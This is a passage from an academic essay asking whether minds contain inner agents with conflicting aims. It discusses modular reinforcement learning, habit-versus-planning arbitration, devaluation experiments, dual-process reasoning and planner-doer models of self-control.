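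Modules that learn must also account for other modules' influence on what happens next. *Q-decomposition for reinforcement learning agents* (2003), by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars, examines this problem in a system where each module has its own reward and reports a value for every action, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total value. Dulberg and colleagues cite the paper as the basis of their modular design. Russell and Zimdars found that the system learns to behave optimally if each module learns the value of an action given what the whole system will actually do afterwards. The system can go wrong if each module learns as though it would make all the later choices itself.

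Suppose an animal has a food module and a safety module, and it picks the option with the highest combined score. Staying at the edge of a clearing scores 6 for food and 6 for safety. If the animal enters the clearing, it must either forage, which scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, or hide in a burrow, which scores 0 for food and 9 for safety. If each module scores the clearing as though it will control what the animal does there, the food module gives it 10 and the safety module gives it 9. The total of 19 is higher than the edge's 12, so the animal enters. It then forages, because 10 is more than 9, and ends up with 10 points instead of 12. If both modules had learned their scores from what the animal actually does in the clearing, they would have given it 10 and 0, and the animal would have stayed at the edge.

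Dulberg and colleagues' simulation used Q-learning, which allows this mistake. Their learners may have made it less often because they discounted future rewards so steeply. Each step of delay halved a reward's value, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of its full value.

### Members with a veto

Instead of adding scores, a system could give each part a veto over any change in behavior. If the food and safety modules each have a veto, the animal stays wherever it starts. If it starts at the edge, the safety module blocks foraging, which would lower the safety score from 6 to 0, and the food module blocks hiding. If it starts in the open, the food module blocks a move to the edge, which would lower the food score from 10 to 6.

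Such an animal has incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between foraging and hiding, it would choose either one if that option became slightly better. Suppose a richer patch of grass makes foraging worth 11 for food and 1 for safety. Both modules prefer this to the old kind of foraging, but the safety module still blocks a move there from hiding, and the food module still blocks a move back.

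Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general version of this connection in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). They studied preferences between gambles that may be incomplete but satisfy the other standard assumptions of expected utility theory. Such preferences always behave like a committee with vetoes. There is a set of utility functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

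John Wentworth uses this idea in his online essay "Why Subagents?" (2019). *Selection processes for subagents* summarises the essay as arguing that some systems of preferences are better modelled as a committee of interacting agents than as a single agent. This is a useful way to describe a chooser who sticks with whatever he has. But the utility functions in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem are mathematical objects, and a man who can't compare a career in music with one in medicine may satisfy the theorem without having separate agents inside him that favour each career.

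A committee with vetoes would also miss opportunities. Suppose the animal could trade 2 points of safety for 10 of food each morning, and 2 points of food for 10 of safety each evening. The safety module would block the morning trade and the food module would block the evening one, so neither would gain anything. If the modules allowed both trades, each would gain 8 points a day.

Wentworth and David Lorell argue in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023) that members of such a committee have reason to make such deals in advance, and that the deals would tend to make the committee's preferences complete. The deals must also be consistent with one another. Suppose the animal gave up 3 points of food for 1 point of safety in the morning, but refused to give up 2 points of food for 1 point of safety in the evening. Reversing both decisions would leave it just as safe with one more point of food, so both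 modules could accept the change. When no such improvements remain, the committee trades food for safety at one rate, so it behaves like a single agent that adds up food and safety with fixed weights.

This argument assumes that the members can foresee the choices ahead, understand what they could exchange, and keep their promises after they have received their own share. People in a parliament can often do these things, but a module that only scores options cannot. If some parts of an animal's mind could bargain this well, their conflict would not show in its behavior. The animal would make steady, consistent trade-offs, even though its food module still scored foraging higher and its safety module still scored hiding higher.

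### When the parts are agents

A part's goal can differ from its purpose. A defence lawyer's goal is to win, for example, though the lawyer's purpose in the legal system is to help produce correct verdicts. Dulberg and colleagues gave their animal a food learner to help keep all its levels in balance, but they didn't reward the food learner for balance. If food became dangerous to the animal and the danger didn't affect its food level, the food learner would still give high values to moves that led to food. Knowing why a designer or natural selection included a part therefore doesn't settle whether it can conflict with the others.

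Their learners also pass the test of shared evidence. All four received the same view of the grid and the same four internal levels, but they could still favour different moves because each was rewarded for something different. They competed for a body that could be in only one place at a time, and each influenced where it went through the values it output. If a consistent push towards one outcome is enough to count as a preference, the learners meet both of Spurrett's conditions, even though their goals were compatible in the long run because the animal could keep all four levels near their targets by dividing its time.

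It is harder to say whether the learners did enough to count as agents. The food learner was more than a weight of 0.6 on food, because it had learned how to reach food from many places and could favour a new direction if the animal was pushed off course. This comes fairly close to the minimum standard for an agent, which is to pursue an end by another route when the first is blocked. But a long detour through unfamiliar squares would probably have needed new learning.

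Whether the four modules were separate agents or just one learner keeping four sets of estimates depends on what each module had learned. In Russell and Zimdars's preferred method, the food module estimates how much food will follow from each action, given how the whole animal behaves. It can make this forecast without trying to get food. In Q-learning, the food module estimates how much food it could get if it chose every later action itself, so it contains something like its own plan. If the other three modules were switched off, it could control the body and look for food straight away. This is a good reason to call it an agent, though a very simple one. Estimating in this way also led the animal into the clearing in the example, so parts that are more like agents can make the whole animal choose worse.

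A module could gain by misreporting its values. When the animal adds honest scores, it stays at the edge and the food module gets 6. If the food module reported that foraging was worth 13, foraging would beat staying at the edge by 13 to 12, and the module would get its true value of 10. The safety module could respond by reporting 14 for hiding. If both kept exaggerating, their reports would soon contain no information about food or danger.

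Each of Dulberg and colleagues' networks would have benefited from exaggerating its estimates, but training gave it no way to learn to do so. Training adjusted each network to make its estimates more accurate, whether or not the animal followed them. If a network overestimated the food to the north, it would be corrected when the food failed to appear. A module that instead adjusted its bids by trial and error to get more food would learn to exaggerate, because larger bids would bring it more food. It could learn this without any understanding of the other modules.

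*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a brain in which several systems perform different tasks at once and compete for limited resources. Each system has private information about how much it needs, and a coordinator divides the resources between them. If a system always received what it requested, it could benefit from requesting more than it needs, so the coordinator needs a procedure that accounts for this.

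One way economists encourage honest reporting is to subtract from each party's gain the loss it causes the others. Without the food module, the animal would hide and the safety module would get 9 points. If the food module's report leads to foraging, the safety module gets 0, so the food module loses 9 of its 10 points and keeps 1. If the animal stays at the edge, the food module loses 3 of its 6 points and keeps 3, so it does better by reporting its true values. For this to work in a brain, the modules would need something they could give up, such as energy or influence over later choices.

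If one part of a system can gain by misleading the others, as with the two umbrella advisers, that is strong evidence that the parts have different aims. It would be more surprising to find a part of an animal's brain that strengthened its signal when other parts opposed it, even though the animal's need had not changed. Even then, researchers would have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a circuit that amplifies every signal when two are close in strength.

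Researchers already use modular learning to describe human behaviour. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that standard reinforcement learning becomes unmanageable in natural surroundings because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of things a person must track. Dividing the work into modules makes the computation manageable, and it might help the brain for the same reason. But a model could accurately predict where people walk whether their brains contained several small agents or one learner that tracked several rewards separately.

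## Dual systems as divided labour

Unlike Dulberg and colleagues' four learners, which used the same method to pursue different rewards, the two systems in the best-known model of habit and planning use different methods to pursue the same reward. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give the example of someone who has to buy toilet paper on the way home from work. Habit would take him along his usual route, quickly and without much thought. Planning would take him past the shop, but he would have to remember the errand and work out a new route. If he came home without the toilet paper, he would have made the same kind of mistake as the man who set out for the supermarket and drove to his office.

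### Stored and computed values

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) applies the two methods to a standard animal experiment. A hungry rat learns to press a lever, which drops a food pellet into a tray, and then to go to the tray for the pellet. If the rat goes to the tray without pressing the lever first, it gets no pellet.

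Both systems estimate the value of an action, which is the probability that the rat will eventually get a reward if it takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. They differ only in how they estimate it.

The habit system stores one number for each action in each situation. Each time the rat acts, the system moves that action's number part of the way towards a target. The target is the value of the food if the action led straight to food, and otherwise the stored value of the best action at the next step. The food's value therefore spreads back to the lever one step at a time. Suppose a pellet is worth 1, both numbers start at 0, and each correction covers half the gap. On the first rewarded trial, the number for going to the tray rises to 0.5, but the number for pressing the lever stays at 0, because going to the tray had no stored value when the rat pressed. On the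 second trial, pressing rises to 0.25 and going to the tray to 0.75. On the third, they rise to 0.5 and 0.875.

The planning system stores a map of what leads to what, along with the value of each outcome. To evaluate pressing the lever, it follows the map forward from the lever to the tray and the pellet. After one rewarded trial, it can give pressing some value, while the habit system's value for pressing is still 0.

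The two systems assign different values to pressing the lever when the food loses its value. Suppose the rat falls ill after eating the pellets and no longer wants them. The planning system can set the pellet's value to 0, follow the same path and calculate that pressing the lever is now worthless. In the habit system, pressing keeps its value of 0.5, because that number contains no information about which food the rat earned. That value will fall only when the rat presses again and experiences the result.

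Habit is quick to use but slow to learn, and it leads to mistakes when the world changes. Planning needs little experience and adapts at once, but it takes time and memory. With three possible actions at each of six steps, there are 3⁶ = 729 paths to consider. A real brain would have to skip many of them, so its estimates would become less accurate the further ahead it looked.

Because both systems estimate the same quantity, each can use the other's output. Daw and colleagues point out that a planner can look a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for everything beyond. Planning can also train habit. In Dyna, a design Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, a program uses its map to simulate experiences and updates its stored values as if those experiences were real. Neither arrangement would make sense if one system estimated food and the other estimated safety.

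Daw and colleagues write that their two controllers are "pursuing identical rational ends". They reject the picture, which economists had often given, of irrational impulses interfering with a rational planner. Spurrett relies on the same idea when he says that the slow planning system has to justify its greater use of resources by preventing errors that the less demanding system would make.

Some researchers doubt that habits consist of stored values. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call the link between habits and this kind of learning tenuous. A habit might instead grow stronger each time a person repeats an action, whether or not a reward follows. It would then contain no estimates, and could not work with the planning system in quite the way Daw and colleagues describe. But it would be even less like a rival agent, because it would only be a record of what the person had usually done.

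### Deciding which system to use

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain arbitrates between the two systems by using whichever estimate is less uncertain. Suppose habit gives pressing the lever a value of 0.8, with a variance of 0.04, and planning gives it 0.3, with a variance of 0.02. The rat would use 0.3, because the estimate with the smaller variance is probably closer to the true value. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, which is different from risk. A rat that knows a lever gives a reward exactly half the time is not uncertain in this sense, although it cannot predict whether the next press will be rewarded.

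In the simulations, planning was more certain at first because it made better use of limited experience. With more training, habit became more certain for pressing the lever, which was two steps from the food, because each step of planning added some error. Planning kept control of going to the tray, which was only one step from the food. It also kept control of both steps when the simulated rat could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, because the rat's experience was then spread over more actions.

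This rule leaves out the time planning takes. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) begin with rats, which often pause at a maze junction and look from one path to the other. The rats do this less after long training, as if they no longer needed to deliberate. Keramati and colleagues propose that an animal should plan only if the reward it can expect to gain from better information is greater than the reward it would miss while thinking.

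Suppose a rat's habit system assigns the left path a value of 6, with no uncertainty. The right path is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8, so its average value is 5 and the habit system favours the left. If planning would reveal the right path's true value, there is a half chance that the rat would switch and gain 2. Otherwise it would stay with the left and gain nothing. Planning therefore raises the expected reward by 1. If planning takes two seconds and the rat usually earns 0.3 per second, it gives up 0.6 while planning, so planning is worthwhile. If it usually earns 0.8 per second, it gives up 1.6 and should go left without planning.

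In tests of the model, simulated rats received 40 or 240 training trials before the food lost its value. Rats trained for 40 trials were still planning, so they immediately became much less likely to press the lever. Those trained for 240 had stopped deliberating after about 100 trials and kept pressing out of habit. As they went on pressing without reward, their average reward rate fell, so they gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate, and they eventually began to plan again.

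The two rules make different predictions about an animal with two levers. If the levers produce equally attractive foods, the choice between them stays close, so Keramati and colleagues expect the animal to keep planning however long it trains. If one food is much better, they expect habit to take over. Under Daw and colleagues' rule, how close the two actions' values are makes no difference. But Keramati and colleagues assume that planning gives perfect information, which they admit is sometimes false, for example when the rules of a task have just changed.

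A third rule takes mental effort into account. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, which Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman published in 2017, proposes that people compare the rewards each system earns in a particular task, after subtracting the effort of planning. Suppose planning always finds an action that earns 10, but 1 is subtracted for effort, leaving 9. Habit takes no effort, and earns 10 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If habit is right 95 per cent of the time, it earns 9.5 on average and is better than planning. If habit is right only 60 per cent of the time, it earns 6 on average and planning is better. The two are equal when habit is right 90 per cent of the time.

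Raising the stakes can make planning better than habit. If every reward is five times as large and the effort stays the same, planning earns 49 and a habit that is right 95 per cent of the time earns 47.5. But if planning were also right only 95 per cent of the time, it would earn 1 less than habit whatever the stakes (8.5 at ordinary stakes and 46.5 at high stakes), so raising them would give no reason to plan.

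Under all these rules, the systems compete only over which one is used. A person whose habit is right 60 per cent of the time gains 3 by switching to planning, and no part of him loses anything. In the animal with a food module and a safety module, by contrast, a change that suited one module could leave the other worse off.

Kool and colleagues object that a rule meant to avoid unnecessary thinking defeats its purpose if it requires much calculation. Keramati and colleagues can reply that a short formula gives the value of the information without any planning. Kool and colleagues suggest instead that people learn from experience how well each system has performed, so that the choice between habit and planning is itself something like a habit. Philosophers have used arbitration too, and *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* applies a winner-takes-all version to self-control.

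### Looking for habits in rats and people

The main evidence for two systems comes from experiments in which food loses its value. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then either let them eat their fill of it or make them ill after they eat it. The rats then return to the lever, which no longer delivers food, so pressing it cannot teach them that the food is now unpleasant. After moderate training, they press much less than rats whose food has kept its value, but after extensive training they press about as often.

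Brain damage can remove either pattern. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, learn the task fairly normally but never develop the habit, however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, behave habitually even after only moderate training. These results are good evidence that the two systems depend on partly different brain structures. Inactivating a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, makes overtrained rats sensitive to the food's value again, so this area may help determine which system is in control.

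None of this suggests that an overtrained rat has a part that still wants the food. If it had one, we would expect the rat to eat the pellets when they were in front of it. A rat that works for pellets it would refuse to eat serves no interest by working, as we should expect if an outdated stored value is driving its behaviour.

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce the same effect in people. By 2018 only one published experiment had done it. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people press keys for two kinds of snack, then let them eat one kind until they no longer wanted it. The 15 who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than the 16 who had trained for one day.

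In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to show that longer training strengthens habits. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist. A square on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Thirty-six students had six training trials and the other 38 had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that it was safe, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. The students with more training did not show stronger habits. Longer training also failed to strengthen habits in a version with loud noises, in a task with rewards, and in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

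Ninety-nine trials is very little practice compared with years of driving the same way home, so these failures do not show that people lack habits. But habits have not been much easier to find in later work. In 2025 *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reported three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who trained for three days cut back their pressing as much as people with less training.

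Some of the behaviour that researchers have called habitual may have been planned. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test that de Wit and others had used and found that people knew enough about the outcomes for that knowledge to have guided them. Researchers can also mistake goal-directed actions for habits when the reward has kept some of its value, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Someone who has eaten plenty of crisps but would still enjoy a few more has a good reason to press a key that earns them. Even when people keep working for something they no longer want, de Wit and colleagues note that the cause could be weak planning rather than strong habit.

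Alternatively, one system might produce both patterns. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, published in 2026, uses one learning model to simulate between 1 and 40 sessions of training. A successful model would weaken the case for inferring two systems from behaviour. It would still have to explain why different kinds of brain damage remove different patterns, which is the objection Daw and colleagues made to earlier theories that merged habit and planning.

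### The two-step task

Most research on human planning has used another method, the two-step task. In one version, the player chooses between two spaceships. The first flies to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the purple planet 30 per cent of the time, and the second does the reverse. On each planet, the player chooses between two aliens, each of which may give treasure. The chance of treasure from each alien changes slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the player has to keep learning.

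Trials on which a ship goes to its less usual planet help distinguish habit from planning. Suppose the player takes the first ship, lands on the purple planet and wins. Habit favours the first ship again because choosing it led to a reward, whereas planning favours the second ship because it is more likely to go to the purple planet. If the best alien on the red planet now gives treasure 40 per cent of the time and the best on the purple planet 60 per cent, the first ship offers a 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46 per cent chance of treasure, and the second 54 per cent.

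People's choices usually look like a mixture of habit and planning. The mixture changes in ways that make sense if planning takes effort. When participants had to remember two numbers during the game, planning had virtually no influence on their choices. Disrupting activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses also made people rely more on habit. Held (2025) lists other influences found in earlier studies, including stress, time and larger rewards.

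Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged this interpretation in 2020 by showing that someone who only plans, but misunderstands the task, can appear to use a mixture of planning and habit. One of their simulated players believed that a particular first choice was unlucky and made a reward less likely whichever second step followed. The player only planned, using this false belief, but the standard analysis found signs of habit. When Feher da Silva and Hare gave real participants clearer instructions, with a story that explained why the rare journeys happened, their choices came mainly from planning.

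If they are right, the mixture is poor evidence for two systems in the human brain. It is worse evidence for two agents, since a single planner with a mistaken belief would be enough to produce it. Their argument does not affect the rat experiments, which rely on a different test.

The original task is also a weak test of arbitration because planning barely increases a player's earnings. An earlier paper from the same group, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016), compared it with a new version. Among 197 people who played the original, those who planned more did not earn significantly more (correlation 0.10). In the new version, each ship always flies to the same planet, but the player can start from either of two places with different ships. A planner who learns that the red planet is rewarding can use this from both places, while a player relying on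 habit has to learn it separately from each. Among the 184 people who played this version, those who planned more did earn more (correlation 0.55).

The 2017 study used both versions to test the prediction about stakes. At the start of each trial, players learned whether the rewards would be five times as large as usual. They planned more when the stakes were high in the new version, but not in the original. If they had followed a simple rule of thumb, such as thinking harder whenever more money is involved, they should have planned more in both. They seem to have considered whether planning would help.

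Kool and colleagues argue that neither of the other rules easily explains this result. Their case against the rule based on uncertainty is good, because multiplying a reward by five does not make either system's predictions more accurate. Their case against Keramati and colleagues' rule is weaker. If every reward in the maze were five times as large on one occasion, knowing the true value of the right path would be worth 5 instead of 1, while the rat's average earnings would hardly have changed. Keramati and colleagues' rule would therefore also favour planning, as long as the habit system could adjust its stored values to the stakes.

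### Chicks and retreating food

Some conflicts are harder to describe as a choice between two tools, because the animal keeps using one that fails. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a cup of food that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If a chick started a metre from the cup and ran half a metre towards it, the cup would end up a metre and a half away. If the chick instead walked a metre away from the cup, the cup would catch up with it. The chicks kept running towards the food, which drove it further away.

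Researchers often attribute such behaviour to a third system, which they call Pavlovian. It makes animals approach things that signal food and withdraw from things that signal danger, regardless of the outcome. One could describe the chick as containing a part that wants to get food and another that wants to run towards food. The second would win every time, preventing the first from getting what it wants.

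A simpler explanation is that chicks approach food by a fixed rule, which works only if moving towards a thing brings it closer. That is true almost everywhere a chick is likely to live, and a chick that had to learn it by trial and error might starve first. It was false in Hershberger's runway, and the chick had no way to correct the rule. The tendency to approach is useful only because it normally leads to food, and here it led away from food, so no part of the chick gained from the chase.

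The approach system also falls short of the minimum standard for an inner agent. If its end was to get food, it never found the other route, which was to walk away. If its end was just to be near food, it failed at that too, since every step towards the cup increased the distance. The only end the chick achieved was running towards the food, which we could call a preference only in the sense that a thermostat has one.

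If the tendency to approach could use the relevant evidence and still opposed eating, that would suggest an aim opposed to getting food. For example, a chick that had learned to walk away from the cup might find a new way to spoil the result whenever it was about to succeed. A fixed response should instead appear whenever its trigger does, regardless of what the rest of the animal is doing.

People show a milder version of the same bias. The prospect of a reward makes them readier to act, and the prospect of a punishment makes them hold back. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, Algermissen and den Ouden tested this bias with pictures of gems. Players had to learn whether to press a button or do nothing for each gem. They could win points on some gems and lose points on others, and the bias sometimes favoured the wrong response. On half the trials,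 a red circle showed that points were worth five times as much. Players responded more slowly when more was at stake, but they did not overcome the bias any better.

In the two-step task, higher stakes can make people plan more when planning earns more reward, but here they did not help people prevent an automatic response from interfering. This fits a fixed error better than a cost-benefit choice between systems. A rival agent that wanted something other than points might also ignore the stakes, so this result alone does not rule one out. But there is no sign of what such an agent would want, and a built-in link between reward and action explains the mistakes without one.

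### Two types of reasoning

Dual-process theories of reasoning describe another kind of inner disagreement. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents. Even someone who has worked this out may still feel that 10 cents is the natural answer.

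Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defended a careful version of this theory in 2013. They define Type 2 thinking by its use of working memory, which lets people hold an imagined situation apart from what they take to be true. Type 1 thinking is autonomous, meaning it runs when triggered and does not need working memory. Other contrasts, such as fast versus slow or biased versus correct, are typical but not necessary, so a fast Type 2 thought would not refute the theory. On their account, Type 1 usually supplies a quick answer, which Type 2 sometimes replaces. Stanovich has also argued that the two types can serve the different interests of genes and persons, but the definitions do not imply this.

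David Melnikoff and John Bargh replied in 2018 that mental processes don't divide cleanly into two types. Psychologists often sort these processes by whether they are conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable. Two types would be enough if these four features always went together, but they don't. A skilled typist intends to write a word, does it with little effort and can stop at any time, but is hardly aware of moving each finger. Four features that can vary independently give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and only two of them have names in the usual theory.

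Evans and Stanovich can answer that these features need not all go together, because they define the types by working memory alone. This protects the distinction but makes it less informative. If a process needed little working memory, we could no longer infer that it was unconscious or uncontrollable, and certainly not that it belonged to a separate system with its own goals.

Wim De Neys proposed a more thorough revision in 2023. He questions the assumption that intuition cannot produce the kinds of answers traditionally attributed to deliberation. In some experiments, people first answer a problem under time pressure while remembering something else, and then answer again with as much time as they like. Many of those who are right the second time were already right the first time, so they did not need deliberation to correct themselves.

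On De Neys's account, a person can have several intuitive answers at once, with different strengths. If one is much stronger than the others, she gives it without further thought. If two are about equally strong, she becomes uncertain and deliberates until one is clearly ahead. Suppose "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8 and "5 cents" has 0.3. She will probably say 10 cents and feel little doubt. If practice with similar puzzles raises "5 cents" to 0.7, she will hesitate and start to check. She hesitates because two intuitions conflict, so the conflict arises before she begins to deliberate.

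This matters for inner agents because a clash of answers is often the main reason for believing in two systems. If De Neys is right, a single type of process can produce that clash. Even if separate systems produced the two answers, both would be answering the same question about the price of a ball. Neither system would gain if the person got it wrong, and showing her that a 10-cent ball brings the total to $1.20 would remove any reason to prefer that answer. The disagreement would be like the one between the two umbrella advisers, who had seen different evidence about the rain.

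Someone solving a puzzle is trying to find the correct answer, so both answers clearly serve one aim. Sally's choice is less clear. The system behind her first thought might favour the pie because it underestimates the effect on her diet, or because it gives the diet no weight. In Daw and colleagues' model, habit and planning cannot differ in the weight they give the diet, because both pursue the same reward. Two systems that learned and planned in the same way but pursued different rewards could still disagree after both had learned everything about the pie and its effects.

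## Dual systems with different aims

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Thaler and Shefrin (1981) divide a person into two parts with conflicting aims, a planner who cares about the person's whole life and a doer who cares only about the present. They wanted to explain why people pay to restrict their own choices. In a working paper with the same title, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) describe Christmas clubs, savings accounts that for many years paid no interest. The clubs were popular even though an ordinary savings account seemed better in every way. Apparently, people joined because the clubs helped them not to spend the money.

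### The planner and the doer

In the model, a person has a fixed lifetime income to spread over several periods. Each period has its own doer, which decides how much to spend and always gets more satisfaction from spending more. It ignores all other periods. The planner spends nothing, and its satisfaction depends on how satisfied all the doers are. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend it at once.

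Suppose a woman has 90 to spend over three years, and each year's satisfaction is the square root of what she spends. If the first doer spends everything, her total satisfaction is √90, or about 9.5. If she spends 30 a year, it is 3 × √30, or about 16.4. A planner that simply added up each year's satisfaction would want her to spend 30 a year.

The planner can impose a rule, such as putting the money in an annuity that pays out 30 a year. It can also change what the doers enjoy, for example by making them feel guilty about spending. If guilt takes away 0.091 of satisfaction for every unit spent, a doer does best to spend 30, but it gets only about 2.7 in satisfaction instead of 5.5. With this guilt in the first two years and none in the third, when only 30 is left, total satisfaction over the three years is about 11. Guilt is better than no restraint but much worse than the rule. But the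 annuity would be little help if her roof started leaking in the second year.

Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank who hires someone to approve loans. The employee judges applicants as well as the owner does, but he does not keep the profits, so he may be careless or lend to his friends. The owner can make him follow a formula, or let him use his judgement and reward him for good loans. In both the bank and the person, the problem is different aims, not a lack of skill. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its account of Thaler's work, similarly says that self-control problems can stop people from carrying out their best plans even if they can work out what those plans are.

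Spurrett accepts that this model is explicitly about conflict, and it seems to meet both of his conditions. The planner and the current doer want different amounts of spending. The doer can express its preference by spending, and the planner through rules and guilt. Telling the doer more about the future would not make it agree, because it gives the future no weight.

Some lapses of self-control fit the model less well. In one of Shefrin and Thaler's examples, a man always orders more than he can eat when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. He would have ordered the right amount by telephone in the afternoon. Since he cannot finish the meal, he has probably misjudged how much he wants because he is hungry, and no part of him gains. Another man prefers fish at three o'clock and meat at dinner. He would enjoy the meat, so he has a reason to buy fish in advance only if he thinks his afternoon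 preference is the right one.

The doer is also hard to see as a lasting agent, because each doer exists for only one period and has no interest in what the next one gets. If the doer is a lasting part of the person, it has to be the system that repeatedly produces these short-sighted preferences. Economists can leave this question open, since Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences.

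### The genes' goals and the person's

Keith Stanovich offers an evolutionary reason why two systems might have different aims. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he argues that automatic processes tend to serve the replication of genes, while reflective ones tend to serve the person's own goals. He starts from Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as vehicles that carry genes from one generation to the next. What is good for the organism usually helps pass on its genes, but not always. A honeybee may die when it stings an intruder, for example, but the sting can still help pass on its genes if it saves relatives that carry copies of them.

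Stanovich describes automatic processes as on a short leash, because natural selection builds in a particular response to a particular kind of situation, such as eating sweet food whenever it is available. Reflective thinking is on a longer leash, since it lets a creature work out what to do in situations its ancestors never faced. A creature that can do this can also adopt goals that do nothing for its genes. For example, a person might decide to have no children and spend her life studying medieval music.

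He does not think the division is exact. Automatic processes include skills that people have practised until they no longer need to think about them, such as a driver's habit of checking the mirror, which serves the driver. Reflective goals may also fail to serve the person who holds them. People pick up ideas from one another, and an idea can spread widely even if it ruins the lives of those who believe it.

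The claim that an automatic process leans towards the genes' goals could mean that it pursues those goals, or only that it produces responses that once helped genes to spread. These two interpretations predict different behaviour when a response no longer has its old effect. Sexual desire helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but it does not fade when a couple uses contraception. If the process behind it pursued replication, it would motivate people to get around the contraception. But people do not usually feel a strong urge to throw away their pills, and few men have a strong desire to donate sperm.

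The persistence of the desire is weaker evidence than the absence of these other urges. The process that produces the desire might be unable to use the information about contraception, just as the process that produces a visual illusion cannot use a measurement. But if it cannot use information about what leads to replication, there is little reason to say that replication is its goal. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness, which fits Sally's taste for pie quite well. If too much sugar made her seriously ill before she had children, her craving would serve neither her nor her genes.

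Stanovich's argument is therefore better evidence of different interests than of different agents. Genes have an interest in what Sally does, but her automatic processes do not represent that interest. One of these processes could still have an aim that differs from hers, such as getting something sweet, and would then be rather like Thaler and Shefrin's doer. Its evolutionary history explains why it might have this aim, but we would have to look at what it does now to find out whether it pursues sweetness or only reacts to it.

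### Two selves as one chooser

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, modeled the conflict between planner and doer as a game. One player is a patient long-run self, and the others are short-run selves that each last one period. The long-run self gets the same satisfaction from the present as the current short-run self, but it also cares about the future. In each period, the long-run self moves first and decides how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self prefers but reduces the satisfaction of both selves. The short-run self then acts.

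Suppose the pie would give Sally 10 units of pleasure tonight and fruit would give her 6. Fruit would also bring a future benefit of 6, which only her long-run self counts. Without self-control, her short-run self would choose the pie. Her long-run self could make her dwell on how unhealthy the pie is, which would reduce her pleasure in it to 4 and, by spoiling the mood, reduce her pleasure in fruit to 5. Her short-run self would then choose the fruit. Her long-run self uses self-control because it values this outcome at 5 + 6 = 11 and letting her eat the pie at only 10.

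A model with a single chooser can describe the same choice without a game. Sally values the pie at 10 and the fruit at 12, but choosing the fruit takes self-control, which lowers its value to her by 1. She takes the fruit because 11 is still more than 10. If self-control lowered the fruit's value by 3, it would be worth only 9 and she would eat the pie.

Fudenberg and Levine proved that this can be done in general, given a few assumptions. Self-control must always have a cost, and enough of it must be able to produce any choice. Satisfaction must change smoothly with the options and the amount of self-control. When the short-run self is indifferent, the long-run self must also be able to tip the balance at almost no cost. Every equilibrium of the game then matches a solution to the problem of a single chooser who pays for self-control, and every solution matches an equilibrium. (An equilibrium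 here means that each short-run self does what is best for it in every situation, and the long-run self plans with this in mind.)

The proof works because the short-run selves have little scope for strategy. Each one acts once, takes the self-control it faces as given and has no reason to consider what the long-run self will do later. The long-run self can therefore predict its response exactly and treat it as a fixed cost. A short-run self that could bluff, bargain or prepare for later conflicts would be much harder to replace with a cost.

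But the equivalence does not show that Sally has only one self. The bank's owner could include the employee's carelessness in her accounts as a business cost, and the employee would still exist. Fudenberg and Levine say that their model describes a single self with two interacting subsystems equally well.

Their savings example shows that the amount a person saves may not reveal whether she finds self-control hard or is simply less patient. In every period she divides her wealth between spending and saving, and her satisfaction is the logarithm of what she spends. She values satisfaction in the next period at δ times its present value. If self-control takes no effort, she saves a share δ of her wealth. If it takes effort γ for each unit of satisfaction she gives up, she saves δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.9 and γ = 1, she saves 0.9/1.1, or about 82 per cent, rather than 90 per cent. A less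 patient person, with δ of about 0.82, would save the same amount even if self-control took her no effort.

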